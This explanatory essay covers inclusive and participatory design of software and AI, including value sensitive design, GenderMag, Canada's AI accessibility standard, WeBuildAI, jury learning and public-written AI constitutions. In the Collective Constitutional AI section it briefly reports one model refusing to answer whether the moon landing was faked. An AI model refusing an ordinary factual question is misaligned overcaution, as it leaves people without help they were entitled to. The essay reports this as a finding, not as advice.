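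The district's main goal was to reverse racial isolation, but the rule gave priority by neighbourhood, and 47% of Black applicants lived outside the qualifying areas. The algorithm's main purpose was to satisfy families' school rankings, which already differed by race and income, so it could work as its designers intended and still leave schools segregated.

Robertson and colleagues trace each of the district's values to an assumption that failed:

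| Value | What the designers assumed | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Families would understand and accept an explanation of the algorithm | No parent they interviewed felt they clearly understood it, and many parents thought it was mostly random |
| Equity | All families could take part equally | Some lacked the time, money or English to do so |
| Good schools | Competition for pupils would improve every school | Parents often judged schools by reputation, and poorer schools lacked the resources to compete |
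| Community | Local schools would have room for local children | Some schools had too few places for the children in their area |

None of these assumptions would appear in a values hierarchy, because they are about what people will do once the system exists. A team could add them by writing next to each requirement what must be true for it to serve the norm. On the benefits form, for example, saving a claim for 30 days helps only if applicants remember their passwords. The team could write that assumption in one line and check it in an afternoon in a library.

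Robertson and colleagues think that talking to families early on might have exposed the mistaken assumptions. They may be right, since a telephone interview was enough for the parent with no car to explain the problem with the hill. But that parent was describing something that had happened, while parents consulted beforehand would have had to imagine using a system that didn't exist yet. The researchers therefore also want people to be able to object after release, in ways that don't favour those with time to spare. They suggest that families might state how much they care about things like distance or language programmes instead of ranking schools.

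### Which values come first?

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits criticized value sensitive design for lacking an ethical theory for deciding which values to support. She also objected to its definition of values as what people "consider important in life", which makes it easy to confuse what stakeholders want with what is morally valuable. If local taxpayers want a council to make its benefits form humiliating so that fewer people claim, their wish fits this definition even if it is morally wrong.

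Van de Poel accepts that people may value things with no moral worth, such as discrimination. He argues that designers should therefore look for the reasons behind a value, preferably by deliberating with others, rather than take stakeholders' statements at face value. Friedman and Hendry have since committed the method to human well-being, justice and dignity. These commitments are enough to reject the humiliating form, but they help much less in deciding how many weeks honest applicants should wait while the council checks for fraud, because both sides can appeal to justice.

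Alan Borning, who helped to develop the method, and Michael Muller also criticized it in 2012 for presuming that some values are universal. Friedman and colleagues had said that findings from psychology and anthropology show certain values, but not all, to be universal. For example, Inuit families living in an igloo have no separate rooms, but their conventions give them some privacy. Friedman and colleagues also listed 13 values that software often affects, from privacy to calmness, and said that the list was incomplete.

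The igloo is a good example, but it also supports the critics. Friedman and colleagues themselves say that a value looks more universal the more abstractly it is described, but designers need the details. Knowing that everybody values privacy in some form doesn't help the council decide whether a couple should share one account. A printed list may also narrow what a busy team looks for, even if it is described as only a starting point.

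### Who can hold up a release?

A team that has chosen its values and written good requirements may still lack the authority to insist on them. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company. She and her colleagues learned that a client who wanted help with its software was involved in harming migrant families. Francine and a co-worker drafted a letter of objection, and her immediate manager seemed supportive. But a senior executive told them, in effect, to do their jobs, and the company hired an outside contractor to help the client.

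Wong argues that most tools for ethical design assume a worker who can change the product after using them. Francine noticed the problem and spoke up, and such a tool could have helped her do little more. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that values may conflict with profit and power, but reply that designers can still show that a better alternative exists. That would help against a manager who claims there is no other way to build the form, but it would not have helped Francine, who objected to the client and had no alternative design to offer.

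Wong suggests changing the processes around the worker. When companies began doing privacy assessments, which data protection laws often require, some employees used them to argue for fairness too. Employees who want to raise a concern may also need allies. In one study, teams at several companies played a game about the harms of AI. The game seemed unlikely to change their products directly, but it helped players find colleagues who shared their concerns. Wong's paper is conceptual and does not show how often such tactics would overcome a determined executive. Wong also warns that drawing attention to this work can put the people who do it at risk.

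A testable requirement can make an objection less personal. The developers of UrbanSim, a program that forecasts how cities will grow, used value sensitive design and connected their software tests to a real traffic light, which turned red whenever a new version failed a test. If the council did the same with its benefits form, a junior programmer who found that the form rejects people with no address could point to the light instead of writing a letter. Someone senior would first have to agree not to release the form while the light is red.

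## How can designers find the people they did not have in mind?

The council's red light can protect applicants with no address only if somebody has thought to write a test for them, and designers most easily think of people like themselves. A list of stakeholders helps, but it includes only the groups that someone on the team can name.

### Designers who picture themselves

In *User Representations*, Akrich (1995) observed that innovators imagine their future users from the start and turn what they imagine into technical choices. But designers often base the imagined user on themselves, assuming that their own preferences and skills are typical of the people who will use the system. Sociologists call this the "I-methodology". Rommes (2000) adds that designers often form their picture of the user unconsciously.

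*Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam*, by Rommes, van Oost and Oudshoorn, describes how this happened in a project meant for everybody. The Digital City opened in January 1994 to involve residents in local politics and introduce them to the internet. Its founders arranged the menus like a city, with a post office for email and a town hall for politics. They translated most of the software into Dutch and put public terminals around Amsterdam, including one in an old people's home. A survey in April 1994 found that only 9% of users were women.

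The main programmer, Félipe Rodriguez, had enjoyed exploring the internet by trial and error and wanted users to have the same fun. He added about six other programs to the menu software, so the same key could do different things in different parts of the city. Joost Flint based the manual on his own experience of learning the system. He wrote that the basics were fairly easy for anyone who had worked with a computer before. In the Netherlands at that time, more men than women had done so.

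Having women on the team did not prevent this. Marleen Stikker started the project after feeling out of place on earlier networks, where she met "boys, mostly science students". Four women and about fifteen men helped plan the city, but Rommes and colleagues found that nobody paid extra attention to women as users. The interface probably doesn't explain the whole 9%, because men also owned most of the computers. Nobody tried a different design for comparison.

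*Configuring the User as Everybody* (Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra, 2004) compares the Digital City with New Topia, a commercial service that people used through a television and a telephone line. According to a summary on AcaWiki, New Topia's makers also wanted to appeal to everyone and did little testing before the launch. Wider testing afterwards showed that the main users were young single men without computers. Most other people found the two services frustrating or uninteresting and stayed away, so the designers could not have learned much about these people by studying existing users.

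### Walking through a screen as somebody else

GenderMag, a method developed by Margaret Burnett and colleagues at Oregon State University, has designers answer questions from the point of view of a user who may work differently from them. It uses three invented users, or personas, who differ in five problem-solving styles. Research has found that these styles vary statistically between women and men.

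| Style | Abi | Pat | Tim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for using technology | To get a task done | To get a task done | For fun |
| Confidence with unfamiliar technology, compared with peers | Lower | Medium | Higher |
| Attitude to risk, including the risk of wasting time | Avoids it | Avoids it | Tolerates it |
| Gathering information | Collects plenty before acting | Collects plenty before acting | Picks out a little and acts |
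| Learning new software | Follows a step-by-step process | Tinkers and reflects | Tinkers, sometimes too much |

A team can change a persona's age, job and pronouns but not its five styles. *Engineering Gender-Inclusivity into Software* (2019) reports that developers who don't use the method tend to design for Tim and overlook Abi. The method assumes that a screen that works for both Abi and Tim will also work for people whose styles fall between theirs.

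The team chooses a task and divides it into subgoals and the actions that each one requires. It then works through the screens, asking three questions, which *Fixing Inclusivity Bugs for Information Processing Styles and Learning Styles* (2019) sets out in full. In short, they are:

1. Will Abi have formed this subgoal on the way to the overall goal?
2. Will Abi know what to do at this step?
3. If Abi does the right thing, will Abi realise this and see some progress?

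The team answers yes, no or maybe, explains why, and names any of the five styles that influenced the answer. A negative answer points to a possible problem. *How to Debug Inclusivity Bugs?* (2022) explains that if the reason involves one of the styles, the problem is an "inclusivity bug", because it will affect people with that style more than others.

Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025), in *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, followed three teams that used GenderMag on their own AI products. One team was designing a screen to help wine growers decide when to water their vines. The screen showed a map of the fields beside graphs of soil sensor readings. The team made its version of the GenderMag persona Abi a 49-year-old farm manager who used male pronouns.

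The first question exposed a problem with the map. Plot A was labeled "OK", and the team wanted Abi to move on to Plot B, which was dry. But Abi likes plenty of information, so one word might not convince him. He would probably stay with Plot A and check its graphs while the vines in Plot B went without water. The team considered this bug critical but did not fix it.

The second question led to a better graph. The team had drawn a blue rectangle over part of it, and moving the cursor there showed when to water and how much. The team asked whether Abi would do that and decided probably not, because nothing explained what the rectangle was for. It replaced the rectangle with a picture of a tap and a drop of water, placed at the date when the field would need watering, and added a dashed line to show what watering would do.

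The third question was about what happened after a click. When Abi selected another plot, the new graphs looked so much like the old ones that nothing seemed to have changed. A confident user might blame the software, but the team expected Abi to blame himself and perhaps give up.

### Do the fixes help real users?

The three teams found 83 inclusivity bugs and fixed 47 of them. They attributed more bugs to Abi's dislike of risk than to any other style, usually because Abi might spend time on a chart and get nothing for it. These bugs are predictions about an imaginary person, and researchers sat in on the sessions and helped look for them. To save time, all three teams used only Abi, so they may have missed problems that would affect Tim.

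The teams found 54 bugs in the first five sessions, but the method never led them to consider a user who doesn't believe the AI. Anderson and colleagues then tried a version that asks the second question twice, once for an Abi who believes the AI's last output and once for an Abi who doubts it. A team whose product predicts frost damage in vineyards discovered that its screen worked only for growers who believed the prediction and gave those who doubted it nothing to do next.

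To find out whether a fix works, researchers have to watch people use the software before and after it. *From Gender Biases to Gender-Inclusive Design* (Vorvoreanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this kind on Microsoft Academic, a search engine for research papers. Ten academics used a paper prototype of the original design, and ten others used one that the researchers had changed after a GenderMag analysis. The researchers counted a failure when somebody asked for help or spent a minute without working out what to do. There were 13 failures with the original design and six with the new one.

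Both women and men did better with the new design, and the gap between them disappeared. But only 11 women and nine men were divided between the two versions, so one or two people could have created or closed a gap. One change made no difference, since four people in each group failed when they tried to cite a paper.

*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment, which tested an AI product with 69 people who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched two AI players compete at a game like noughts and crosses, on a board of 36 squares where four in a row wins. Charts explained one player's moves. The team that made the charts had improved them with Abi in mind. Of the participants, 35 used the improved version and 34 used the original.

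The researchers scored how well people understood the AI player's behaviour. The average score was 129 with the improved charts and 109 with the original ones. Among people whose styles were mostly like Abi's, the averages were 141 with the improved charts and 113 with the originals. The gap between men's and women's scores shrank by 45%.

The overall gain is less certain than it looks. Hamid and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, because earlier studies had all found that GenderMag helped. This gave *p* = 0.049, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. A two-sided test, which can also detect harm, would have given about 0.098.

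People with the improved charts were slightly worse at predicting the AI player's next move, although this difference could have been chance (*p* = 0.089). One of the improvements was a list of the five moves that the AI had rated highest on its previous turn, which was out of date if the opponent's reply changed the game. At one such point, 20 of the 34 people with the original charts predicted the right square, compared with eight of the 35 who could see the list. A change can therefore help people understand a system in general while misleading them about what it will do next.

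### Is Abi a stereotype?

Abi has low confidence with computers, dislikes risk and is more typical of women than of men. A team that spends an afternoon asking what Abi would fail to understand could end up with a lower opinion of women. Some feminist scholars object more generally that design rules based on gender make the division between women and men seem more fixed than it is.

The method's defenders reply that it finds problems by style and doesn't require knowing anyone's gender. Abi can be Abigail or Abishek, and Tim can be Timothy or Timara. According to *From GenderMag to InclusiveMag* (2019), Pat comes as both Patricia and Patrick, with identical styles, to show that the styles are what matter. Abi's low confidence is also a reason to change the software, whereas people usually use a stereotype as a reason to expect less of someone.

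The results of the Microsoft Academic study support part of this reply. Only three of the 20 participants matched Abi or Tim in all five styles, and the rest had a mixture. So it makes sense to consider the styles separately, but a designer who remembers Abi as "what women are like" will be wrong about most women. A team worried about this could keep the table of styles and drop the names. That would lose some of the vividness that helps people imagine a user, and the researchers in these studies did not test whether that matters.

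A persona represents only people its creators have already thought about. The persona Abi, for example, can see the screen, use a mouse and read English. To learn about people who can't do one or more of these things, a team needs to meet them.

### Designing with disabled people

Inclusive design for disability starts with the people a product is most likely to shut out. Designers recruit them, work with them on the design, then check whether the result also suits everyone else. The standard example is the dropped kerb, a short ramp from the pavement to the road. Cities built dropped kerbs for wheelchair users, but they also help people with pushchairs, suitcases and heavy carts. This wider benefit isn't guaranteed. Hamid and colleagues call the opposite effect a "curb-fence", and suspected one when people with the improved charts made slightly worse predictions.

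Designers have to recruit these people deliberately. Suppose one user in 100 relies on a screen reader, which reads a page aloud. If a team picks 20 users at random for a test, the chance that none of them uses a screen reader is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The team could run a careful test, fix every problem it found and still release a product that blind people can't use.

Canada now has a national standard that applies this approach to AI. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2, 2025) requires that people with disabilities be able to take part in every stage of an AI system's life, from creating the data to monitoring the results. Before an organisation uses a system that affects disabled people, it must pay them or their organisations fairly to test whether the system is accessible. It must also seek their views when it buys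 a system.

The standard is voluntary, and the agency that wrote it has no power to enforce it. OCAD University, whose professor Jutta Treviranus chaired the committee, gives the release date as 3 December 2025. The agency plans to begin reviewing this first edition within four years. Organisations can have their systems assessed against the standard, but it sets few numerical limits. For example, a system must perform "comparably" for people with disabilities, so an organisation has to decide how large a gap in performance still counts as comparable.

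The standard describes what it calls statistical discrimination, which can occur even when the data includes the right share of disabled people. For example, software might watch students through a camera during an exam and flag unusual eye movements. Even if blind students make up 1% of both the student population and the training examples, the software has learned what is usual, and it may still flag a blind student's eye movements. Collecting data from a wider variety of people, as Macnish advises, would therefore not be enough in this case.

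For this reason, the standard requires an alternative that is as quick, cheap and convenient as the AI. A blind student must be able to ask for a human invigilator without penalty, and a deaf person must be able to choose a human sign language interpreter over an AI one.

Under the standard, whether data is suitable also depends on how it is used. A hypothetical example is a set of face data from 100,000 people, over 90% of them without disabilities, photographed in a laboratory. An airline could use it to help flight attendants check passport photos, as long as a person can promptly identify anyone the system fails to recognise, but a company could not use it to control the door of a building if nobody is there to let people in.

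### What an average hides

After release, a team can count who succeeds. Suppose a benefits form has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are disabled. The form works for 95% of the other users and 65% of the disabled ones:

| | Users | Succeed | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Disabled | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 920 | 80 |

Disabled people make up a tenth of the users but account for 44% of the failures. A manager who looks only at the overall success rate of 92% may well be satisfied.

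The average can even rise while the form gets worse for the people it already fails. If an update raises the success rate to 97% for the larger group and lowers it to 55% for disabled users, the overall rate rises to 92.8%. A team that watches only the overall rate would count the update as an improvement. Canada's standard therefore requires organisations to report results separately for people with disabilities.

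A single figure for all disabled people can also hide a problem. If 30 of the 100 use screen readers and none of them can finish the form, while 65 of the other 70 can, the overall rate is 65%. That figure doesn't show that the form fails every screen reader user while the other 70 do almost as well as everybody else. Results can also be grouped by characteristics other than disability or gender. Anderson et al. (2021), in *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles*, divided people's results by the GenderMag styles, using a 36-question questionnaire. Few members of the public would complete that before claiming a benefit, but paid testers might.

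Dividing users into smaller groups makes each group's success rate less certain. If 13 of 20 people succeed, the rate is 65%, but the true rate could easily be from 43% to 82%. Small groups also threaten privacy, since a success rate for the only two blind employees in a company nearly reveals how each of them did. With groups this small, it is usually better to ask the people who failed what went wrong.

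### From a known problem to a change

Designers have to keep counting a system's users after release because the system can develop emergent bias when its users or their circumstances change. But a team that knows about a problem may not act on it. The Digital City's organisers knew from their survey that 91% of users were men and did not treat this as urgent. *Gendered User-Representations* reports that the survey influenced which users they hoped to have in future. Yet later versions of the Digital City required more expensive computers, and the organisers abandoned projects to make it available to poor people because of the difficulty and cost.

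San Francisco's school board, by contrast, voted to redesign its assignment system once it was clear that schools had become less diverse. The board had the authority to do so, and reducing segregation was already one of its goals. The Digital City had promised access for everyone, but nobody had set a target that would make 9% count as a failure.

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to count. Under the Canadian standard, an organisation must acknowledge complaints, give a timetable for dealing with them, let people complain anonymously and allow appeals. It must also keep a public register of harms and disputed decisions. The register could help someone who has had a bad experience find out that 50 other people have had the same one.

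But the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many people a system fails. If the wine growers' team was right about Abi, some people who get stuck will blame themselves and see no reason to complain. Complaints also help only if somebody is willing to act on them. Danielle Johnson and the other mothers on Universal Credit had a clear complaint that the department understood, and they still had to go to court.

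Letting staff override the system can help a person immediately. The Canadian standard gives people a choice between a decision made without AI and one that a human has checked. Correcting decisions by hand takes a lot of staff time if many people need it. The British department estimated an hour and a half for each correction. An override also leaves the software unchanged, so the next person with the same problem has to ask for one too. If an organisation records every override and the reason for it, it can at least see which rule its staff repeatedly override.

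The last resort is to switch the system off. The Canadian standard requires this when a system deteriorates so much that it no longer meets the criteria for accessibility or equity, and the system must stay off until the organisation fixes the problem. Switching off the benefits form would take it away from the 920 people who can use it because of the 35 disabled people who can't. Managers will be reluctant, and the agency that wrote the standard can't force them. The decision would be easier if the council had kept enough staff to take claims by telephone, and it needs those staff anyway to offer a human alternative.

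An organisation that buys its software may be unable to fix it. Under the standard, buyers should include a right to halt or end the contract if the system stops meeting the criteria. An employer could not rewrite a shared hiring model, but such a clause would let it stop paying for the model. A supplier with 156 customers might take notice if several of them did this.

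## What happens when affected people help to write the rules?

In participatory design, the people a system affects take part in decisions about it. If a council only pays blind testers to try its benefits form, it learns where they get stuck, but its managers still decide what to change.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) traces participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1960s, where it was meant to give workers a say in planning their jobs and workplaces. The best-known projects came in the 1970s and 1980s, as employers brought computers into factories and newspapers. Norway's Iron and Metal Workers' Union studied the new systems with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard so that its members could bargain over them. In the UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, researchers and Nordic graphic workers' unions designed tools for laying out newspaper pages and tried them out as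 mock-ups.

If an employer ignored these workers, it had to deal with their union. People who claim a benefit or comment on news articles seldom have a union, so their influence depends largely on what the system's owner offers them.

### From being asked to deciding

Suppose the council must decide how long applicants can leave a claim unfinished. It could consult applicants by interviewing a few and then choosing the number of days itself. It could collaborate by having applicants and programmers work out a rule together, though managers could still reject it. Or it could let applicants decide by promising in advance to adopt whatever they vote for. The council could describe any of these as participation. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) argues that participatory AI projects vary widely and have no shared set of principles.

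Designers often consult affected people after making the main design choices. ORES has predicted the quality of Wikipedia edits since 2015, and other tools use its scores to find vandalism. For *Keeping Community in the Loop*, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 people with a stake in ORES, including editors and programmers. They identified five values, including that people should have the final say over algorithms and that tools should encourage different groups of editors.

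One of the 16 was ORES's creator, who had designed most of its models. He had wanted other people to be able to reproduce its scores and experiment with them, and Smith and colleagues found that these values still influenced how the community used ORES. Researchers can rarely ask a program's author what values went into the code. His answer supports Macnish's claim, but only for values he knew he held. He was also a co-author of the study, but took no part in analysing the interviews.

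### Twenty-three models vote on food

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and canteens to charities such as food pantries. A dispatcher chooses a charity for each donation, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day, one dispatcher may have more than 100 donations to place. A fifth of the charities were getting 70% of the donations, often because dispatchers chose places that were convenient or that they remembered using recently. Sending food to the nearest charity saves volunteers' time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer neighbourhoods can receive less.

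Lee and colleagues spent a year building a program to recommend charities. The participants were three employees, eight people from recipient charities, six donors and six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one). The researchers drew on earlier interviews to pick eight factors, such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since a charity's last donation.

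Each participant then looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary charities and chose which should get the food. One might be ten minutes away in an area with 10% poverty, and the other 40 minutes away in an area with 50%. From these choices, a learning program estimated a score for each charity,

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈,

where each *x* is a factor and each β is the importance that participant seemed to give it.

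Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, then compared them with the learned model and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. The two methods could bring out different values in the same person. One employee's written rules favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs of charities, she thought about real deliveries and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the learned model because she considered travel time more important in practice.

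When a donation arrives, each of the 23 models ranks all the eligible charities. The program combines the rankings by the Borda rule. If there are *m* charities, a model gives *m* − 1 points to its first choice, *m* − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero for its last. All but one of the participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the employees, 24% to the recipients, 19% to the volunteers and 11% to the donors. That gave each employee about 15 votes out of 100 and each donor about two.

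These weights can change who gets the food. Suppose three charities are eligible, and the members of each group agree with one another:

| Group | Votes | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Third choice (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 46 | Nearest | Largest | Poorest |
| Recipients | 24 | Poorest | Largest | Nearest |
| Volunteers | 19 | Poorest | Nearest | Largest |
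| Donors | 11 | Poorest | Largest | Nearest |

The nearest charity gets 46 × 2 + 19 = 111 points, the poorest gets (24 + 19 + 11) × 2 = 108, and the largest gets 81. The nearest one wins, although three of the four groups preferred the poorest. If each group had 25 votes, the poorest charity would win by 150 points to 75. The participants favoured the employees because they knew the whole operation, but this means three people can nearly outvote the other 20.

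The dispatcher sees the program's top twelve charities and how each group ranked them, then makes the final choice. Most participants liked this because a person may have information the program lacks. One employee gave the example of a charity that loves peaches and makes peach pies.

Lee and colleagues tested the program on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every charity gets the same number of donations and 100 if one charity gets them all. The index was 68 for the dispatchers' decisions and 42 for the program's. The program also assigned food to poorer areas, where the median poverty rate was 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

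These are good results, but they come from a simulation, so no charity had to accept the food and no volunteer had to deliver it. They also don't show how much the participants contributed. Choosing charities at random produced an index of 32, so almost any program that ignores the dispatchers' habits would have spread the food more evenly than they did.

What the staff learned is better evidence of the participants' influence. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but some volunteers considered the charities' needs as important as travel time. One employee began to suspect that she had been hearing mostly from people who complained.

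### Choosing a jury for online comments

The participants in Pittsburgh knew that a model would vote on their behalf. In jury learning, the operator of a system chooses whose judgements the system follows, and those people may never find out that they were chosen.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used a collection of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five annotators from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 annotators had also given details such as their race, gender and politics. Gordon and colleagues trained a program to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, rather than pooling the ratings. The program used the comment's text, the groups the annotator belonged to and the annotator's earlier ratings.

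The operator then chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury, for example six women and six men. The program picks annotators who match, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 juries with the same make-up and uses the median result. In the researchers' test, a result of 1 or more counted as toxic.

Changing one juror can reverse a close decision. If the program predicts a rating of 0.5 for six jurors and 1.6 for the other six, the average is 1.05 and the comment counts as toxic. If the operator replaces a stricter juror with another lenient one, the average falls to 0.96 and the comment passes. The program can show the operator the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

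Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for a hypothetical platform, and could use the juries from 16 of them. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors found in the original data, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. On average, they reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that annotators had disagreed about more than usual.

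The moderators' choices probably don't account for all of that 13.6%. The two programs also make predictions differently, and the new one was more accurate even when both predicted the ratings of the same ordinary annotators. A fairer comparison would use the new program twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with juries that match the original data. A reversed decision also isn't necessarily better, since people disagree about which comments are toxic.

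The accuracy figures show a clearer improvement. On the five-point scale, the standard classifier's predictions differed from Black annotators' ratings by 1.12 points on average and from white annotators' by 0.87. The new program reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60, so a platform that wants to take Black users' views into account would at least have a better estimate of them.

But jury learning predicts the views of people who rated some comments once and have no say in how a platform uses the results. The operator could choose racists for the jury, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, or blame the jury for an unpopular decision. The researchers recommend publishing the jury's make-up. They also describe an imaginary platform whose members test different juries and agree on one, which would make jury learning much more participatory without changing the software.

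### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried letting the public write a constitution for one of Anthropic's models. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match it by race because the recruitment company's tools did not cover that, and they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

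Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding any. In total, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the AI's principles would not give it a way to do so.

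Polis then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of the first group that agreed by the share of the second. They worked down from the highest score until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score included was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). Finally, they reworded the statements as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

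Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than bad. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. Its answers could also be more direct. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

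The reduction in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's principle about disabled people. However, Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how far such models follow any particular principle. The two constitutions differed in style as well as authorship, so perhaps Anthropic's staff could have achieved the same reduction by describing good behaviour more often.

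When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the experiment, about respect for disability rights, to the model's constitution. This was only one principle among many, but the staff who wrote the original constitution had not included it.

### How the counting method picks the winner

*Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) describes social choice theory as a way to turn people's preferences into numbers and combine them. There are many ways to combine them, and they can give opposite answers.

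Suppose 1,000 people vote on two statements. Group A has 900 members and group B has 100:

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Support in group A | 95% (855 people) | 75% (675 people) |
| Support in group B | 20% (20 people) | 75% (75 people) |
| Support overall | 87.5% | 75% |
| The groups' support multiplied | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 | 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56 |

Statement 1 wins if the organisers count everyone's votes together, but statement 2 wins if they multiply the groups' levels of support together. Neither would have reached the cut-off of 0.723 for the public's constitution. Leaving both out would also have consequences, because the model would still have to respond in some way when the subject came up.

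Which method seems fairer depends on the content of the statements. If statement 1 is that a chatbot need not work with screen readers, and group B relies on them, multiplying protects blind people from the majority. If it is that the chatbot should refuse to write racist jokes, and group B enjoys them, multiplying lets 80 people block a rule that 875 want. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so whoever picks the method has to judge when a minority deserves a veto.

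*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, since multiplying the groups' agreement rates was meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. But it protects only the groups that Polis finds. If disabled people make up 5% of each of two groups and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and goes into the constitution.

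Participants can also help choose the method. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a way for citizens to divide a budget. Before the algorithm runs, they vote on how much of the money should depend on votes for individual projects, how much should depend on broader fields of impact, and how much weight each field should have. This gives them more control than a fixed formula would, but somebody still has to decide how to count that initial vote.

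### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on how the company's models should behave. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings, but did not read the Model Spec itself.

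OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time, and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the Spec itself matches public opinion, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and acknowledged that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules.

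OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model looked for patterns and suggested changes. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed, as the AI model had not, that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read the answers of millions of people. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals and decided which to adopt.

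One adopted change concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, gives both wordings. The old rule allowed "general" persuasive political content. The new one allows persuasive political content for a broad or unspecified audience and clarifies that it can be about a particular politician or party. Both forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

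OpenAI turned down two other proposals, at least for now. Many participants wanted the models to tailor political content more closely to its audience, but OpenAI feared large-scale political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed more research and better safeguards.

OpenAI's refusal to allow more tailored political content is easy to defend. Participants judged one answer at a time, and someone who sees nothing wrong with a single tailored message might object to ten million of them. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether they would object to that many, or whether the final wording of the adopted changes was what they had meant.

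The reported result was therefore a change to the rules. OpenAI collected participants' rankings before it changed anything, so we can't use them to judge whether ChatGPT's answers later moved closer to what participants wanted. OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment.

Governments can also involve people outside the office that runs a system. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil-society organisations learned about a city's public register of algorithms and one of its systems, Avola, and then did a mapping exercise together. The ombudsmen and organisations were included because they protect citizens from harm by public services. They may well spot a harm that the staff have missed, but the official in charge of Avola still commissions any changes to it.

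### Unpaid work, limited power and small samples

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people mainly to make its product look legitimate. They also pointed out that participation is often work, including labelling the data that AI systems learn from, and that organisations may not properly recognise or pay for it.

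The projects described here paid at least some of the people involved. Lee and colleagues offered $10 an hour, and Gordon and colleagues paid moderators $40 for a survey of 30 to 45 minutes. Money makes it easier to take part but may not be enough. Eight of the 23 participants in Pittsburgh dropped out after the first session or two because their jobs or schedules had changed. A single parent with two jobs would probably have found it hard to attend four or five sessions over a year, whatever the pay.

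Paying people doesn't give them power either. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes systems built from models that many people contribute. The paper argues that this gives contributors a legitimate claim on how the system is used, but the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves and stress that they had not put collective governance into practice. Contributors can't necessarily remove their part later or stop the owner from using it in ways they dislike.

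*The Right to AI* (2025) adds that people may tire of repeated consultations that lead to nothing. Later consultations could then be less representative, since the people who still turn up may be those with the most time or the strongest opinions.

Affected people know things designers don't, which gives defenders of participation a good reply to the charge that it is only for show. Young argues in *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People* that advice from affected people can direct technology towards real problems. The volunteers in Pittsburgh corrected a mistaken belief about themselves even though they had fewer than half as many votes as the staff.

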